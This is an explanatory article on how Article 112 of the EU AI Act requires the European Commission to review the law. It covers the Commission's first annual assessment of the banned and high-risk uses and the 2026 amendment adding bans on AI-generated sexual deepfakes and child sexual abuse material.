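# Article 112 of the EU AI Act: how the law is evaluated and reviewed

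## What Article 112 requires, and who can act on the results

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages up to August 2028. Article 112 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to check regularly whether the law needs changing. The Commission must review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and the bodies that enforce the law and the law as a whole at longer intervals. It sends most of the results to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states.

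The legislators gave their reason for Article 112 in Recital 174, one of the numbered explanations before the binding articles of an EU law. They cited "rapid technological developments" and the technical expertise needed to apply the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 174*). In its first report under Article 112, in May 2026, the European Commission called the Article "a specific monitoring instrument".

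A report under Article 112 does not change any rule by itself. The possible response depends on which part of the Act the finding concerns. For most parts, the Commission can only propose a change, which Parliament and the Council must then agree to.

### The parts of the Act under review

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, which Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, shows these categories as a pyramid. Prohibited practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and finally all other systems, which the Act does not regulate.

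Article 5 bans certain practices, such as social scoring. A system can count as high-risk either because it is part of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or because its use appears in Annex III, the list for stand-alone systems. Annex III has eight area headings, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration, with specific use cases under each. Software that filters job applications, for example, is a use case under employment. Who can change Annex III depends on whether the change is to an area heading or a use case.

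Article 50 sets transparency duties. For instance, providers must let people know that they are dealing with a chatbot, and mark synthetic images as synthetic. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, with duties that depend on what the models can do. For some of these rules, companies can rely on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply.

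Article 112 repeatedly mentions the AI Office and the AI Board. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since July 2026 it has also supervised certain AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own model and those inside very large online platforms. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states and advises on how to apply the Act.

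### The duties and their deadlines

Seven of the thirteen paragraphs give the Commission something to assess. The table follows the wording on the European Commission's *Article 112* page.

| Paragraph | Subject | Deadline | Repetition | Recipient | Must the Commission publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Need to amend Annex III and the Article 5 bans | Once a year after entry into force | Yearly, until the delegation period in Article 97 ends | Parliament, Council | Not stated |
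| 2 | New or wider area headings in Annex III; the Article 50 list; supervision and governance | 2 August 2028 | Every four years | Parliament, Council | Not stated |
| 3 | The whole Act, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency | 2 August 2029 | Every four years | Parliament, Council | Yes |
| 5 | The AI Office: its functioning, powers and resources | 2 August 2028 | None | Parliament, Council | Not stated |
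| 6 | Progress on standards for energy-efficient development of general-purpose models | 2 August 2028 | Every four years | Parliament, Council | Yes |
| 7 | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk | 2 August 2028 | Every three years | None named | Not stated |
| 13 | Enforcement of the Act | 2 August 2031 | None | Parliament, Council, European Economic and Social Committee | Not stated |

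The evaluations of the AI Office and of enforcement happen only once, while the rest repeat on different schedules. The second evaluation of the codes of conduct is due by August 2031, the second reports on area headings and energy standards by August 2032, and the second evaluation of the whole Act by August 2033.

Paragraph 7 is the loosest of the seven. It requires the Commission to evaluate how well voluntary codes of conduct work, but doesn't require it to send the evaluation to anyone. These codes are commitments to apply some of the high-risk requirements to systems that aren't legally required to meet them.

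Paragraph 6 requires a review of progress on standards for *developing* general-purpose models in an energy-efficient way, and of whether further measures, including binding ones, are necessary. The Article does not require a much broader review of the energy that AI consumes.

Paragraph 4 adds a list of matters to which the paragraph 2 reports must pay specific attention:

- the money, technology and staff of the national authorities
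- the fines and other penalties that member states have applied
- the harmonised standards and common specifications adopted so far
- the number of companies entering the market, and how many of them are small or medium-sized

The placement of this list is odd. In the Commission's 2021 draft, a shorter version applied to the evaluation of the whole law, which was then in paragraph 2. The negotiators later inserted a new paragraph 2 before it, but the cross-reference still points to paragraph 2. Read literally, the text requires the figures on staffing and fines in the 2028 report but not in the full evaluation a year later. This looks like a leftover from the draft, though it may be deliberate, since the 2028 report also covers supervision and governance.

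Five further paragraphs govern how the Commission carries out these evaluations and reviews. Under paragraph 8, the AI Board, the member states and the national authorities must give the Commission information on request and without undue delay. Companies are not on that list, so the Commission must rely on their voluntary cooperation, or on powers elsewhere in the Act, for information that only they hold. Paragraph 9 requires the Commission to take into account the positions of the Board, Parliament, Council and "other relevant bodies or sources", but it may disagree with them.

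Paragraph 11 tasks the AI Office with developing an "objective and participative methodology" for judging levels of risk and deciding which new systems belong in Annex III, Article 5 or Article 50. It sets no date, although the first yearly assessment was due only a year after the Act entered into force. Paragraph 12 covers the sectors listed in Section B of Annex I, which have their own approval regimes. They include civil aviation, cars, railways and, since July 2026, machinery. Any amendment or delegated act that affects these sectors must take account of their existing procedures and authorities.

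Paragraph 10 requires the Commission to submit proposals to amend the Act "if necessary", taking into account technology, health and safety, and fundamental rights. Similarly, the reports under paragraphs 3 and 13 come with a proposal "where appropriate". The Commission decides whether each condition is met, so it could report a gap in the law and propose nothing, and it would be hard to argue that it had breached the Article.

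### From a finding to a change in the law

The use cases in Annex III are the only part of the lists under Article 112 review that the Commission can change on its own initiative. It does so by delegated act, a measure that changes parts of a law under a power that Parliament and the Council have granted and can revoke. The *Article 7* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out the conditions. To add or modify a use case, the Commission must find that the systems are meant for use in one of the areas already listed and that they pose at least as great a risk as the systems already there (eleven criteria guide that comparison). To remove one, it must find that the system no longer poses any significant risk and that the deletion would not lower the overall level of protection.

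As an invented example, suppose a yearly assessment found that schools were using AI to predict which pupils would drop out, and that bad predictions harmed pupils as much as bad admissions software, which is already on the list. Education is an existing heading, so the Commission could draft a delegated act adding the new use case. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission first consults experts from every member state. It then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object; either can extend that by another three. An objection from either blocks the act; otherwise it enters into force without a vote. The EU treaties make objecting fairly hard, since Parliament needs a majority of all its members and the Council needs a qualified majority.

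Now suppose the assessment had found equal harm from software that sets personal prices in online shops. Ordinary shopping falls under none of the eight headings, and the Commission cannot add a ninth. It would have to propose a legislative amendment, and Parliament and Council would have to agree on the same text. New bans in Article 5 take the same route, and so do additions to the list of systems in Article 50. (The Commission does have a smaller power there: if it finds an industry code on marking AI-generated content inadequate, it can lay down common rules for carrying out the existing duties.)

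Parliament and Council used the legislative route in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among other changes, they added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. As usual, the Commission proposed the amending law, and Parliament and Council settled its content. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, it entered into force three days later, and the bans have applied since 2 December 2026. In recital 10 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Parliament and Council recalled that Article 112(1) keeps Article 5 under review, and cited the spread of such systems since 2024 as the reason to amend it. The recital mentions the duty to review but no finding from an actual review.

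The delegated route may not be open yet. The site artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 December 2027 as the date Article 7 starts to apply, along with the other high-risk rules for Annex III. If that is right, the Commission cannot add a use case by itself before then, whatever its yearly assessments find. This is open to dispute, because the postponement refers to AI systems "classified as high-risk", and a power to amend a list isn't a rule about any particular system. But a cautious Commission might well wait until that date anyway.

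### When the yearly check ends

The yearly duty has an unusual end date. It lasts only as long as the delegation period in Article 97, the time for which the Commission may adopt delegated acts at all. For Annex III that period is five years from 1 August 2024. It renews itself for another five years unless Parliament or Council opposes the extension at least three months before the end, and the Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the end. On a plain count this gives:

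- about 1 November 2028: last date for the Commission's report on the delegation
- about 1 May 2029: last date for Parliament or Council to oppose an extension
- 1 August 2029: end of the first period
- 1 August 2034: end of the second period, if neither institution objects

If nobody acts, the yearly checks continue. Five can take place in the first period. The first check was due in August 2025, but the Commission missed the deadline, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*.

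Parliament and Council have to decide by May 2029 whether to extend the power. They will have the August 2028 reports by then, but the evaluation of the whole Act isn't due until three months later. They can also revoke the power at any time.

Read literally, paragraph 1 means that either step would end the yearly check of both Annex III and the bans in Article 5. Ending the check of the bans is hard to justify, because the Commission has no delegated power over Article 5. For example, if Parliament withdrew the power over Annex III because it disliked how the Commission used it, the yearly check of the bans would also lapse.

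The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 112, as the full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. However, it added two unrelated delegated powers to Article 97 that run for five years from 27 July 2026, so Article 97 now contains two delegation periods. The sensible reading is that the yearly check follows the period that started in 2024, because that period covers Annex III.

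### How the Article took shape

Article 112 began as Article 84 of the Commission's proposal of April 2021, COM(2021) 206. The draft required the Commission to check Annex III once a year, but not the list of bans. The Commission also had to evaluate the whole law three years after it began to apply and every four years after that, and to evaluate codes of conduct on the same timetable. The Commission proposed that its delegated powers have no fixed end date. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows the draft beside the amendments that Parliament adopted in June 2023.

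The member states proposed the first changes in the Council of the EU's compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It reduced the checks of Annex III to one every 24 months, to continue only until the Commission's delegated power to amend the annex expired. It also limited that power to a renewable five-year term and let the Commission remove use cases as well as add them.

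Parliament, by contrast, wanted far more review. It added the Article 5 bans, the transparency list and the area headings to the yearly check, and it wanted an evaluation of the whole law every two years. Four other parts of Article 112 come from Parliament's amendments, some almost word for word: the evaluation of the AI Office, the method for judging risk, the requirement to take sectoral law into account, and the later assessment of enforcement, including whether an EU agency is needed.

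The final text combines parts of Parliament's and the Council's versions. The yearly schedule and the check of Article 5 come from Parliament's version, and the end date comes from the Council's. The area headings and Article 50 moved to the four-yearly report, as they already had in Algolia's *Article 84*, a copy of the negotiated text from before the renumbering. For codes of conduct, the Council had kept the four-year interval and Parliament wanted two years, so they agreed on three.

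The final Article omits some of Parliament's proposals entirely. Parliament had wanted the evaluations to cover investment in AI, the competitiveness of the European AI sector and the law's environmental impact. It had also wanted the Commission to consult stakeholders for every review and attach the results to its report. Instead, the Article only requires the Commission to take "other relevant bodies or sources" into account, as the 2021 draft already did. Paragraph 6, on energy-efficient models, was in none of the three opening positions. The closest text was a line in Parliament's list about the sustainability of foundation models, as general-purpose models were then called.

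## How the Commission made its first annual assessment

The European Commission finished its first yearly check of the banned and high-risk uses in May 2026, nine months late. In its 18-page *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission found one potential gap in the bans, concerning AI that generates sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. It listed ten other kinds of use for monitoring and proposed no change to Annex III.

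### Scope and legal tests

The Commission assessed only the bans in Article 5 and the use cases in Annex III. It left out AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also left out the eight area headings in Annex III, which it does not have to review until August 2028.

The AI Act contains no test for new bans, so the European Commission derived one from the reasons behind the existing bans. Two conditions must both hold:

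- a new or emerging practice undermines EU values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Article 5 does not yet cover it
- other EU law leaves a gap that makes it necessary to revisit the bans

The second condition is open to interpretation, and a strict reader could use it to reject nearly every new ban, because almost any harmful use of AI touches some EU law on data protection, consumers or crime. The Commission concedes that other laws may not deal with the whole risk, since they approach a problem from different angles and with different means of enforcement. It doesn't say how much overlap would make a ban unnecessary.

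For new high-risk use cases, the Commission applied the two conditions in Article 7: an existing area, and a risk at least equal to that of the systems already listed. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out the eleven criteria for comparing the risks:

- the system's intended purpose
- how widely people use it, or are likely to
- the type and amount of data it processes, especially sensitive data
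- how autonomously it acts, and whether a human can override it
- harm it has already caused, or significant concerns about likely harm
- how severe the harm could be, and how many people or which groups it could affect
- how far people depend on the outcome, for instance because they cannot opt out
- imbalances of power, and vulnerability due to age or circumstances, for example
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome (harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible)
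- the size and likelihood of the benefits
- how far existing EU law provides redress or prevents the risk

Article 7 does not weight these criteria or specify which of the listed systems should serve as the benchmark. In one case, the Commission stayed within a single area and compared cameras that detect traffic offences with the law-enforcement uses in Annex III. It found the cameras less risky because they mostly concern administrative offences, which have milder consequences than crimes.

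The Commission describes the threshold as "a demonstrable and comparable risk" and says public concern alone is not enough. This is slightly stricter than Article 7, which counts significant concerns about likely harm if, for example, reports or documented allegations support them.

Article 7 has a separate test for removing a use case, but the Commission named no candidates.

### What the member states said

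The AI Office put its questions to four subgroups of the AI Board between 13 May and 5 June 2025. According to the European Commission, most member states present at the meeting on prohibitions saw no need to change Article 5, and nine of the 27 member states said so in writing. On Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, "many" of those present saw no need for changes, and seven member states said so in writing.

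The governments' main reason was timing. The bans had applied for little more than three months, the rules on enforcing them would not apply until August 2026, and the Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on high-risk systems. The governments expected to have more to say once they had some experience. That is a fair reason to postpone a judgement, but it's weak evidence that the lists are complete.

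A few governments did raise specific uses of AI. One suggested banning systems intended to develop or distribute malware. Others raised therapy chatbots, personalised learning, and AI that helps authorities grant driving or firearms licences. The Commission rejected high-risk status for most software that people use to teach themselves, because it found little evidence of serious harm and no incidents.

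### What the consultation measured

From 6 June to 18 July 2025, the Commission ran a public consultation, mainly to collect examples for its guidelines on high-risk systems. The questions for the annual assessment came at the end. They are Questions 50 to 54 in the form completed by Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group (*Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*, 2025).

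The European Commission received 547 responses, 409 of them from organisations. Companies sent 150, associations 93, civil society organisations 56 and consumer organisations only five. Respondents who chose "other organisation" sent 81, and research institutes, universities and think tanks sent the remaining 24. The 138 people who answered in a personal capacity included 35 independent experts, 34 providers of AI systems and 28 academics.

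Slightly more than 10% of respondents, or roughly 60, proposed new bans. Around 20%, or about 110, wanted to expand Annex III by adding use cases or areas or by widening existing use cases. The Commission reports that a "significant number" considered the list of bans sufficient, but according to a footnote, this includes everyone who did not comment on the question. The Commission treated respondents who did not comment on Annex III the same way.

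The form allowed respondents to skip questions, and some did. Liberties (2025), a civil liberties group, listed the questions that it "chose to respond to". eco's *Targeted Stakeholder Consultation on Classification of AI Systems as High-Risk*, from a German internet industry association, covers "selected questions". On additions to the bans, the form had only a text box for examples, with no yes-or-no question. A company could have left the box empty because it thought the bans needed no additions or because it had never read them.

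The percentages are therefore a minimum for how many respondents wanted changes, and very weak evidence of how many were satisfied. If only 150 of the 547 had considered the question on bans (an invented figure), the 60 or so proposals would come from 40% of those 150. The Commission doesn't say how many respondents explicitly endorsed the lists, so the real proportion is unknown.

This matters less than it might, because the Commission assessed the proposals against its legal tests rather than by how many respondents supported them. Homo Digitalis, for example, asked for bans on emotion recognition by migration and law enforcement authorities and on AI that predicts migration movements at borders. The Commission put emotion recognition in migration on its monitoring list, but decided that suggestions to ban AI in migration management did not appear to meet the threshold.

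### How the Commission filtered 3,791 incidents

For evidence of actual harm, the Commission used the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database run by the OECD. It took the 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024, just after the negotiations on the AI Act ended, and 31 May 2025. It also consulted a repository of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, mainly to design its method.

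The Commission first sorted the incidents into six categories and set four of them aside. The numbers below are approximate, calculated from the shares the Commission gave. The table combines two of the discarded categories because the Commission gave no separate figures for them.

| Category | Share | Approximate number | Examined closely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act or covered by other EU law, such as privacy and copyright cases | Almost half | Under 1,900 | No |
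| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving cars | About 10% | 380 | No |
| Covered by the transparency duties in Article 50, or hypothetical risks that had caused no harm | The remainder | 380 or more | No |
| Potentially relevant to Article 5 | About 20% | 760 | Yes |
| Potentially relevant to Annex III | About 10% | 380 | Yes |

The Commission then compared the last two groups, about 1,140 incidents, with the existing rules. Some of the 760 incidents in the Article 5 group, such as those involving emotion recognition at work, already appeared to fall under a ban. For others, there was too little information to judge. A "considerable number" were not clearly covered, and these led the Commission to look at sexual deepfakes and scams.

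Of the 380 incidents in the Annex III group, a "substantial portion" probably matched a listed use case. These included software that scans CVs and an algorithm that wrongly flagged people on housing benefit for fraud. A "considerable number" fell under an area heading without clearly matching any use case, many of them about political disinformation.

The European Commission attributes these vague quantities to the database's short summaries, which often don't allow a precise classification. That is reasonable, but the Commission gave rough percentages for the first sorting, which relied on the same summaries. The missing numbers would be the most useful, because they would show how many harmful incidents the law does not cover.

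The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* shows that the database has its own limits. Language models classify events in news reports as incidents, hazards that could plausibly cause harm, or neither, and the OECD doesn't verify the reports. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so the database may count some incidents twice. The OECD switched to this method in November 2024, in the middle of the Commission's period, and then began reclassifying older entries.

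The Commission acknowledges that the data are incomplete and unverified, and that many incidents happened outside Europe. It says less about which harms make the news. The media often report a fake nude image of a schoolgirl, but a person whom a program has ranked last for a flat may not even know about it. Many Annex III uses involve similar decisions about jobs, loans and benefits, where harm can go unnoticed, so the smaller number of Annex III incidents doesn't show that these uses do less harm. Media attention also shifts over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) found rising coverage of some themes and declining coverage of others.

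The evidence was also old when the Commission published its findings, as the incident data had ended almost a year earlier and the consultation had closed ten months earlier. Citing the AI Incident Database, a separate collection of media reports, TIME reported that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 had passed the total for 2024, though part of the rise reflects greater media attention. The Commission says it limited the period its incident data covered to leave enough time for analysis. That would make sense for a report due in August 2025, but it doesn't explain why the Commission added no newer incidents during the nine-month delay. It did update the legal background, which includes a policy paper and a legislative proposal from November 2025.

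### One potential gap and a list for monitoring

Article 5 already bans certain AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. The European Commission concluded that neither ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images, because they don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. This satisfies the first condition for a new ban. The Commission said much less about the second condition and did not examine which other EU laws apply to such systems or where those laws fall short. It called the gap "potential" and promised further analysis.

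The table lists the other uses that the Commission marked for monitoring. The first four concern Article 5 and the rest concern Annex III, although stakeholders raised chatbots under both.

| Use | Raised by | Main reason for not acting yet |
|---|---|---|
| AI for developing or spreading malware | One member state | EU cybersecurity and cybercrime law seems to cover it |
| Emotion recognition in sensitive settings, such as migration | Stakeholders | No evidence that the high-risk rules are insufficient |
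| Addictive design and "dark patterns", which steer users into unwanted choices | Stakeholders | Existing bans cover the worst cases; other EU law may cover more |
| Scams and financial fraud | Stakeholders, incident data | Existing bans may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Therapy chatbots and AI companions | One member state, stakeholders | Existing law covers some of the risks |
| Licences and permits, for example for firearms | One member state | Scant evidence of high risk |
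| Essential services missing from Annex III, such as tenant screening and motor insurance | Stakeholders | Guidelines and data on harm still to come |
| Debt collection | Stakeholders | Extent of use and harm unclear |
| Critical infrastructure, beyond safety components | Stakeholders | Extent of use and harm unclear |
| Political disinformation | Incident data | Existing law covers some of the risks; guidelines still to come |

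Only two of these ten entries came from the incident data, which again suggests that news reports are a poor way to find less visible harms.

The Commission's reasoning on emotion recognition is circular. It saw no need for a ban because there was no evidence that the high-risk rules were failing to protect people. But those rules don't apply until December 2027, so there could be no such evidence yet.

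More generally, the European Commission argued that it was too early for firm conclusions. Authorities could not yet enforce the bans, and member states were still designating those authorities. This argument is strongest on whether existing law already deals with a risk, because that depends on how the law works in practice. It is weaker for comparisons of risk under Article 7. For example, whether using AI to price motor insurance is as risky as using it to price health insurance depends on what insurers do and how it affects their customers, which the Commission could have studied in 2025. The Commission also states that the legislators meant the monitoring to run even before the high-risk rules apply.

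The Commission writes that a fuller evaluation of the bans will be possible only after they have applied for at least a year. This seems to have become outdated during the delay, since the bans had applied for more than fifteen months by the date of the report.

### Therapy chatbots and tenant screening under the tests

Therapy chatbots offer mental health support through conversation. If the maker markets one as a treatment for a specific condition, it is probably a medical device and must meet strict requirements. Many makers present their chatbots as wellbeing tools instead. The European Commission thought that the existing bans could cover the most harmful of these, and that the duty to tell users they are talking to a machine reduces some of the remaining risk. It therefore saw no clear gap in the existing rules that called for a new ban.

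Most therapy chatbots seem to fall outside the existing high-risk areas in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. None of them is health or companionship, though Annex III does cover chatbots that recognise emotions, under biometrics.

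The Commission answered that most of these chatbots fit none of the *use cases* listed in Annex III. That doesn't settle whether the Commission can add them, which under Article 7 depends on whether they fit one of the listed *areas*. If they don't, only Parliament and the Council can add them, however much evidence of harm the Commission collects. The Commission promised to monitor the chatbots before considering changes to Annex III, but didn't mention this obstacle.

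The Commission also didn't compare the chatbots' risk with that of the listed systems. Several criteria point towards high risk: the chatbots process sensitive data, talk to vulnerable people without a human present, and can cause harm to health, which Article 7 never treats as easily reversible. But users can stop at any time, and some may benefit. *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026) says that such products have caused documented deaths in Europe, and calls them the problem that the Commission "couldn't classify". Smith goes too far in placing them entirely outside the high-risk rules, given the exception for emotion recognition.

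Tenant screening is an easier case. Landlords use screening software to decide who gets a flat, so it fits most naturally under access to essential services. *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the Act's recitals define these broadly, as services people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. Housing fits that description well. But a system is high-risk only if it falls under one of the specific use cases listed for the area. These include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but they don't mention tenant screening, or motor and home insurance.

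The case for adding tenant screening would rest on how its risk compares with that of uses already listed, most obviously credit scoring. Applicants for a flat depend on the outcome, usually can't opt out, and have less power than the landlord. Some screening tools may already count as high-risk because they assess creditworthiness. The Commission left many such questions to its guidelines, which can explain the existing use cases but cannot add new ones. It notes in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

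The AI Office plans to collect data, with help from national authorities, on actual harm from the services the guidelines don't cover. This may be difficult because the Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of high-risk systems. The authorities will therefore hear least about systems that are not yet on the list.

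## From findings to law: the deepfake ban, AI companions and missed deadlines

The Commission's first report pointed to one potential gap in the bans, and seven weeks later Parliament and the Council signed a law that closed it. The report probably had little influence on this, since Parliament had already backed a ban in March. In May, the Commission decided only to monitor AI companions, but four months later it proposed rules for them in a separate law. In both cases, politicians acted without waiting for the yearly assessment to reach a firm conclusion.

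### How the new bans came about

The assessment and the amending law, the Digital Omnibus, ran in parallel.

| Date | Yearly assessment | Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | First assessment due | |
| 19 November 2025 | Still unfinished | Commission proposes the law, without new bans |
| Early March 2026 | Commission tells a member of Parliament that the existing bans do not cover sexual deepfakes | Lawmakers and governments are already pushing for a ban |
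| 26 March 2026 | | Parliament adopts its negotiating position, including a ban |
| 20 May 2026 | Commission adopts the first report | |
| 16 June 2026 | | Parliament approves the final text |
| 8 July 2026 | | Parliament and Council sign the law |
| 2 December 2026 | | The new bans start to apply |

The European Commission proposed many changes in November, but no new ban. Pressure for a ban grew around the turn of the year, when people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real women and children.

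The Commission made its statement about the existing bans in a letter to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament. Bertuzzi reported the letter on 11 March. In comments on a draft compromise text, Finland warned that adding prohibited practices to Article 5 could complicate and delay the Omnibus. Delay mattered because the high-risk rules that the Omnibus was meant to postpone would start to apply in August unless it passed in time.

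The European Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, so it doesn't show how many members supported the bans.

### What the bans prohibit

The text of the ban is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it, with an exception where national law allows it, for example for police investigations or tests of a system's safeguards.

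Taken alone, these two points could have outlawed almost any capable image generator. Paragraph 1a therefore narrows them. A provider may not put a system on the market in either of two situations:

- making such material is the system's intended purpose
- the system can foreseeably and repeatably produce it without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that comes to light

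Suppose a photo-editing app lets users undress the people in their pictures if they phrase the request cleverly. If the company has no working filter, it breaks the law even though it never advertised the function. It complies if it reliably blocks such requests and closes loopholes when people report them, even if someone occasionally gets through. The recitals list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. What counts as adequate depends on the state of the art, so the standard will rise as filters improve.

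A deployer, meaning an organisation or person using the system, breaks the ban only by using the system *for the purpose* of making the prohibited material. This includes deliberately getting around a lawful system's safeguards. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A pupil who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is therefore probably not covered by the ban and has to be dealt with under criminal law, although the ban may cover the app's provider.

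The ban on non-consensual intimate material doesn't cover cartoons and other unrealistic depictions. It also doesn't cover edits, such as a new background, that don't increase exposure or change the sexual activity shown. A company whose system is meant to produce nude images of real people must provide a reliable way to collect and prove those people's consent.

Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

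### What the assessment contributed

The review system probably did not work as intended here. Recital 10 of the amending law refers to Article 112(1), and the law followed in July after a finding in May, but Parliament had adopted its position eight weeks before the report. It approved the final text less than four weeks after the report.

The best evidence that the assessment had influence is the letter to Lagodinsky. Two weeks before Parliament adopted its position, the Commission wrote that Article 5, which bans some manipulative and exploitative AI, did not already prohibit these systems. It later repeated this conclusion in the report. Opponents of a new ban could otherwise have argued that Article 5 was enough, so the letter may have made the ban easier to defend. But it can't have started the campaign, because lawmakers and governments were already asking for a ban.

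The report also left most of the difficult legal questions open, including how a ban would fit with other EU law and how to prohibit harmful tools without prohibiting general image generators. Parliament and Council dealt with these two in the amending law. They aligned the bans with existing directives on child sexual abuse and violence against women, and explained why the limits on free expression were proportionate.

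Because of the nine-month delay, the assessment may have missed its best chance to influence the law. Sexual deepfakes had appeared in both the incident data and the consultation by July 2025. If the Commission had finished the report by that autumn, it could have included a ban in its own November proposal. It might still have decided against one, since it called the gap only "potential" in May 2026.

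### AI companions and the EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026, four months after putting AI companions on its monitoring list, the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, short for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". One of the act's aims is to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems, according to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* page.

Under the proposed EU KIDS Act, children under 13 could not open social media accounts, and further age restrictions would apply to those under 15, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Platforms would also have to build safety into the design of their services. The proposal also covers games, app stores and AI chatbots. In Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says that chatbots could no longer act as "human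 friends" to minors, a restriction meant to reduce the risk that children become emotionally dependent on them.

None of this is law yet. Parliament and the Council must first agree on a text, and either could change or drop the rules on chatbots.

Monitoring companions in May and proposing rules in September are technically consistent, because the first report concerned only the lists in the AI Act, which the KIDS Act would leave alone. The separate law also avoids the problem that Annex III has no area heading for companionship. Still, four months is a short time to collect evidence that the Commission had planned to gather "in the coming years", and the political push for child protection online had begun much earlier. In September 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had announced an expert panel on age limits for social media.

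The proposal would also leave part of the original concern unaddressed. The member state that raised therapy chatbots was worried about their effect on people's mental health in general, and adults use them too. For adults, the AI Act's existing rules and other EU law remain the main protection. Companions are still on the AI Office's agenda. In November, it offered the Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups, two discussion topics, AI companions and AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

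### Was the first report legally late?

The Commission postponed the first report several times. *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by June 2025 the Commission had moved it from early August to the autumn, because the rules for general-purpose models were about to apply and took priority. The August date was hardly realistic anyway, since the public consultation closed only two weeks before it. In March 2026 the Commission expected to finish in April, but it adopted the report on 20 May.

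Whether the Commission also broke the law depends on how Articles 112 and 113 fit together. Article 112(1) requires an assessment "once a year following the entry into force" of the Act, which most naturally means that the first was due by 1 August 2025. But under Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, except for certain chapters that apply earlier or later. Article 112 is in none of the earlier chapters, so artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. On that view, the Commission had no enforceable duty in 2025, and its report was ten weeks early.

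This defence is weaker than it looks because it makes the words "following the entry into force" pointless for the first two years. Article 97 has the same mismatch, since it also applies only from August 2026 but gives the Commission delegated power from 1 August 2024. The legislators seem to have counted both periods from entry into force without checking them against Article 113. The Commission itself doesn't use the defence, and describes the first report as fulfilling its obligation under Article 112(1).

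A better defence is that the Article sets how often the Commission must assess the lists but gives no deadline for submitting the findings. The Commission questioned governments and the public between May and July 2025, so it could argue that the assessment began on time and only the report was slow. That would be a strained reading, because an assessment without conclusions is of little use to Parliament, but a court might allow some time for writing the report. The first report was probably late, but there is enough doubt to make a lawsuit unattractive.

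### The second assessment

The second assessment was due by August 2026, counting from the Act's entry into force. That is little more than two months after the first report. The Commission says only that the assessment is due "in 2026" and that it will publish the findings once they are final. Under that wording, it could finish the assessment in December and publish in 2027.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a second report or a date for one. At the AI Board's meeting on 18 November, the Board took stock of recent AI capabilities and incidents, and member states described their work on prohibited practices. These discussions could inform an assessment, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) doesn't mention one. The Board's next meeting is expected in early March, but its subgroups can meet sooner, so a report could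 come before then.

The second assessment should be more informative than the first if the Commission uses the new evidence. Authorities have been able to enforce the original bans since August 2026, but a report finished this year could draw on only a few weeks of experience with the new bans.

### What can compel the Commission

Members of Parliament can ask the Commission questions, and the EU treaties oblige it to reply, but not to do what the questioner wants. The letter to Lagodinsky is a fair example of what such pressure achieves. He obtained a useful legal conclusion and a target date, which the Commission then missed.

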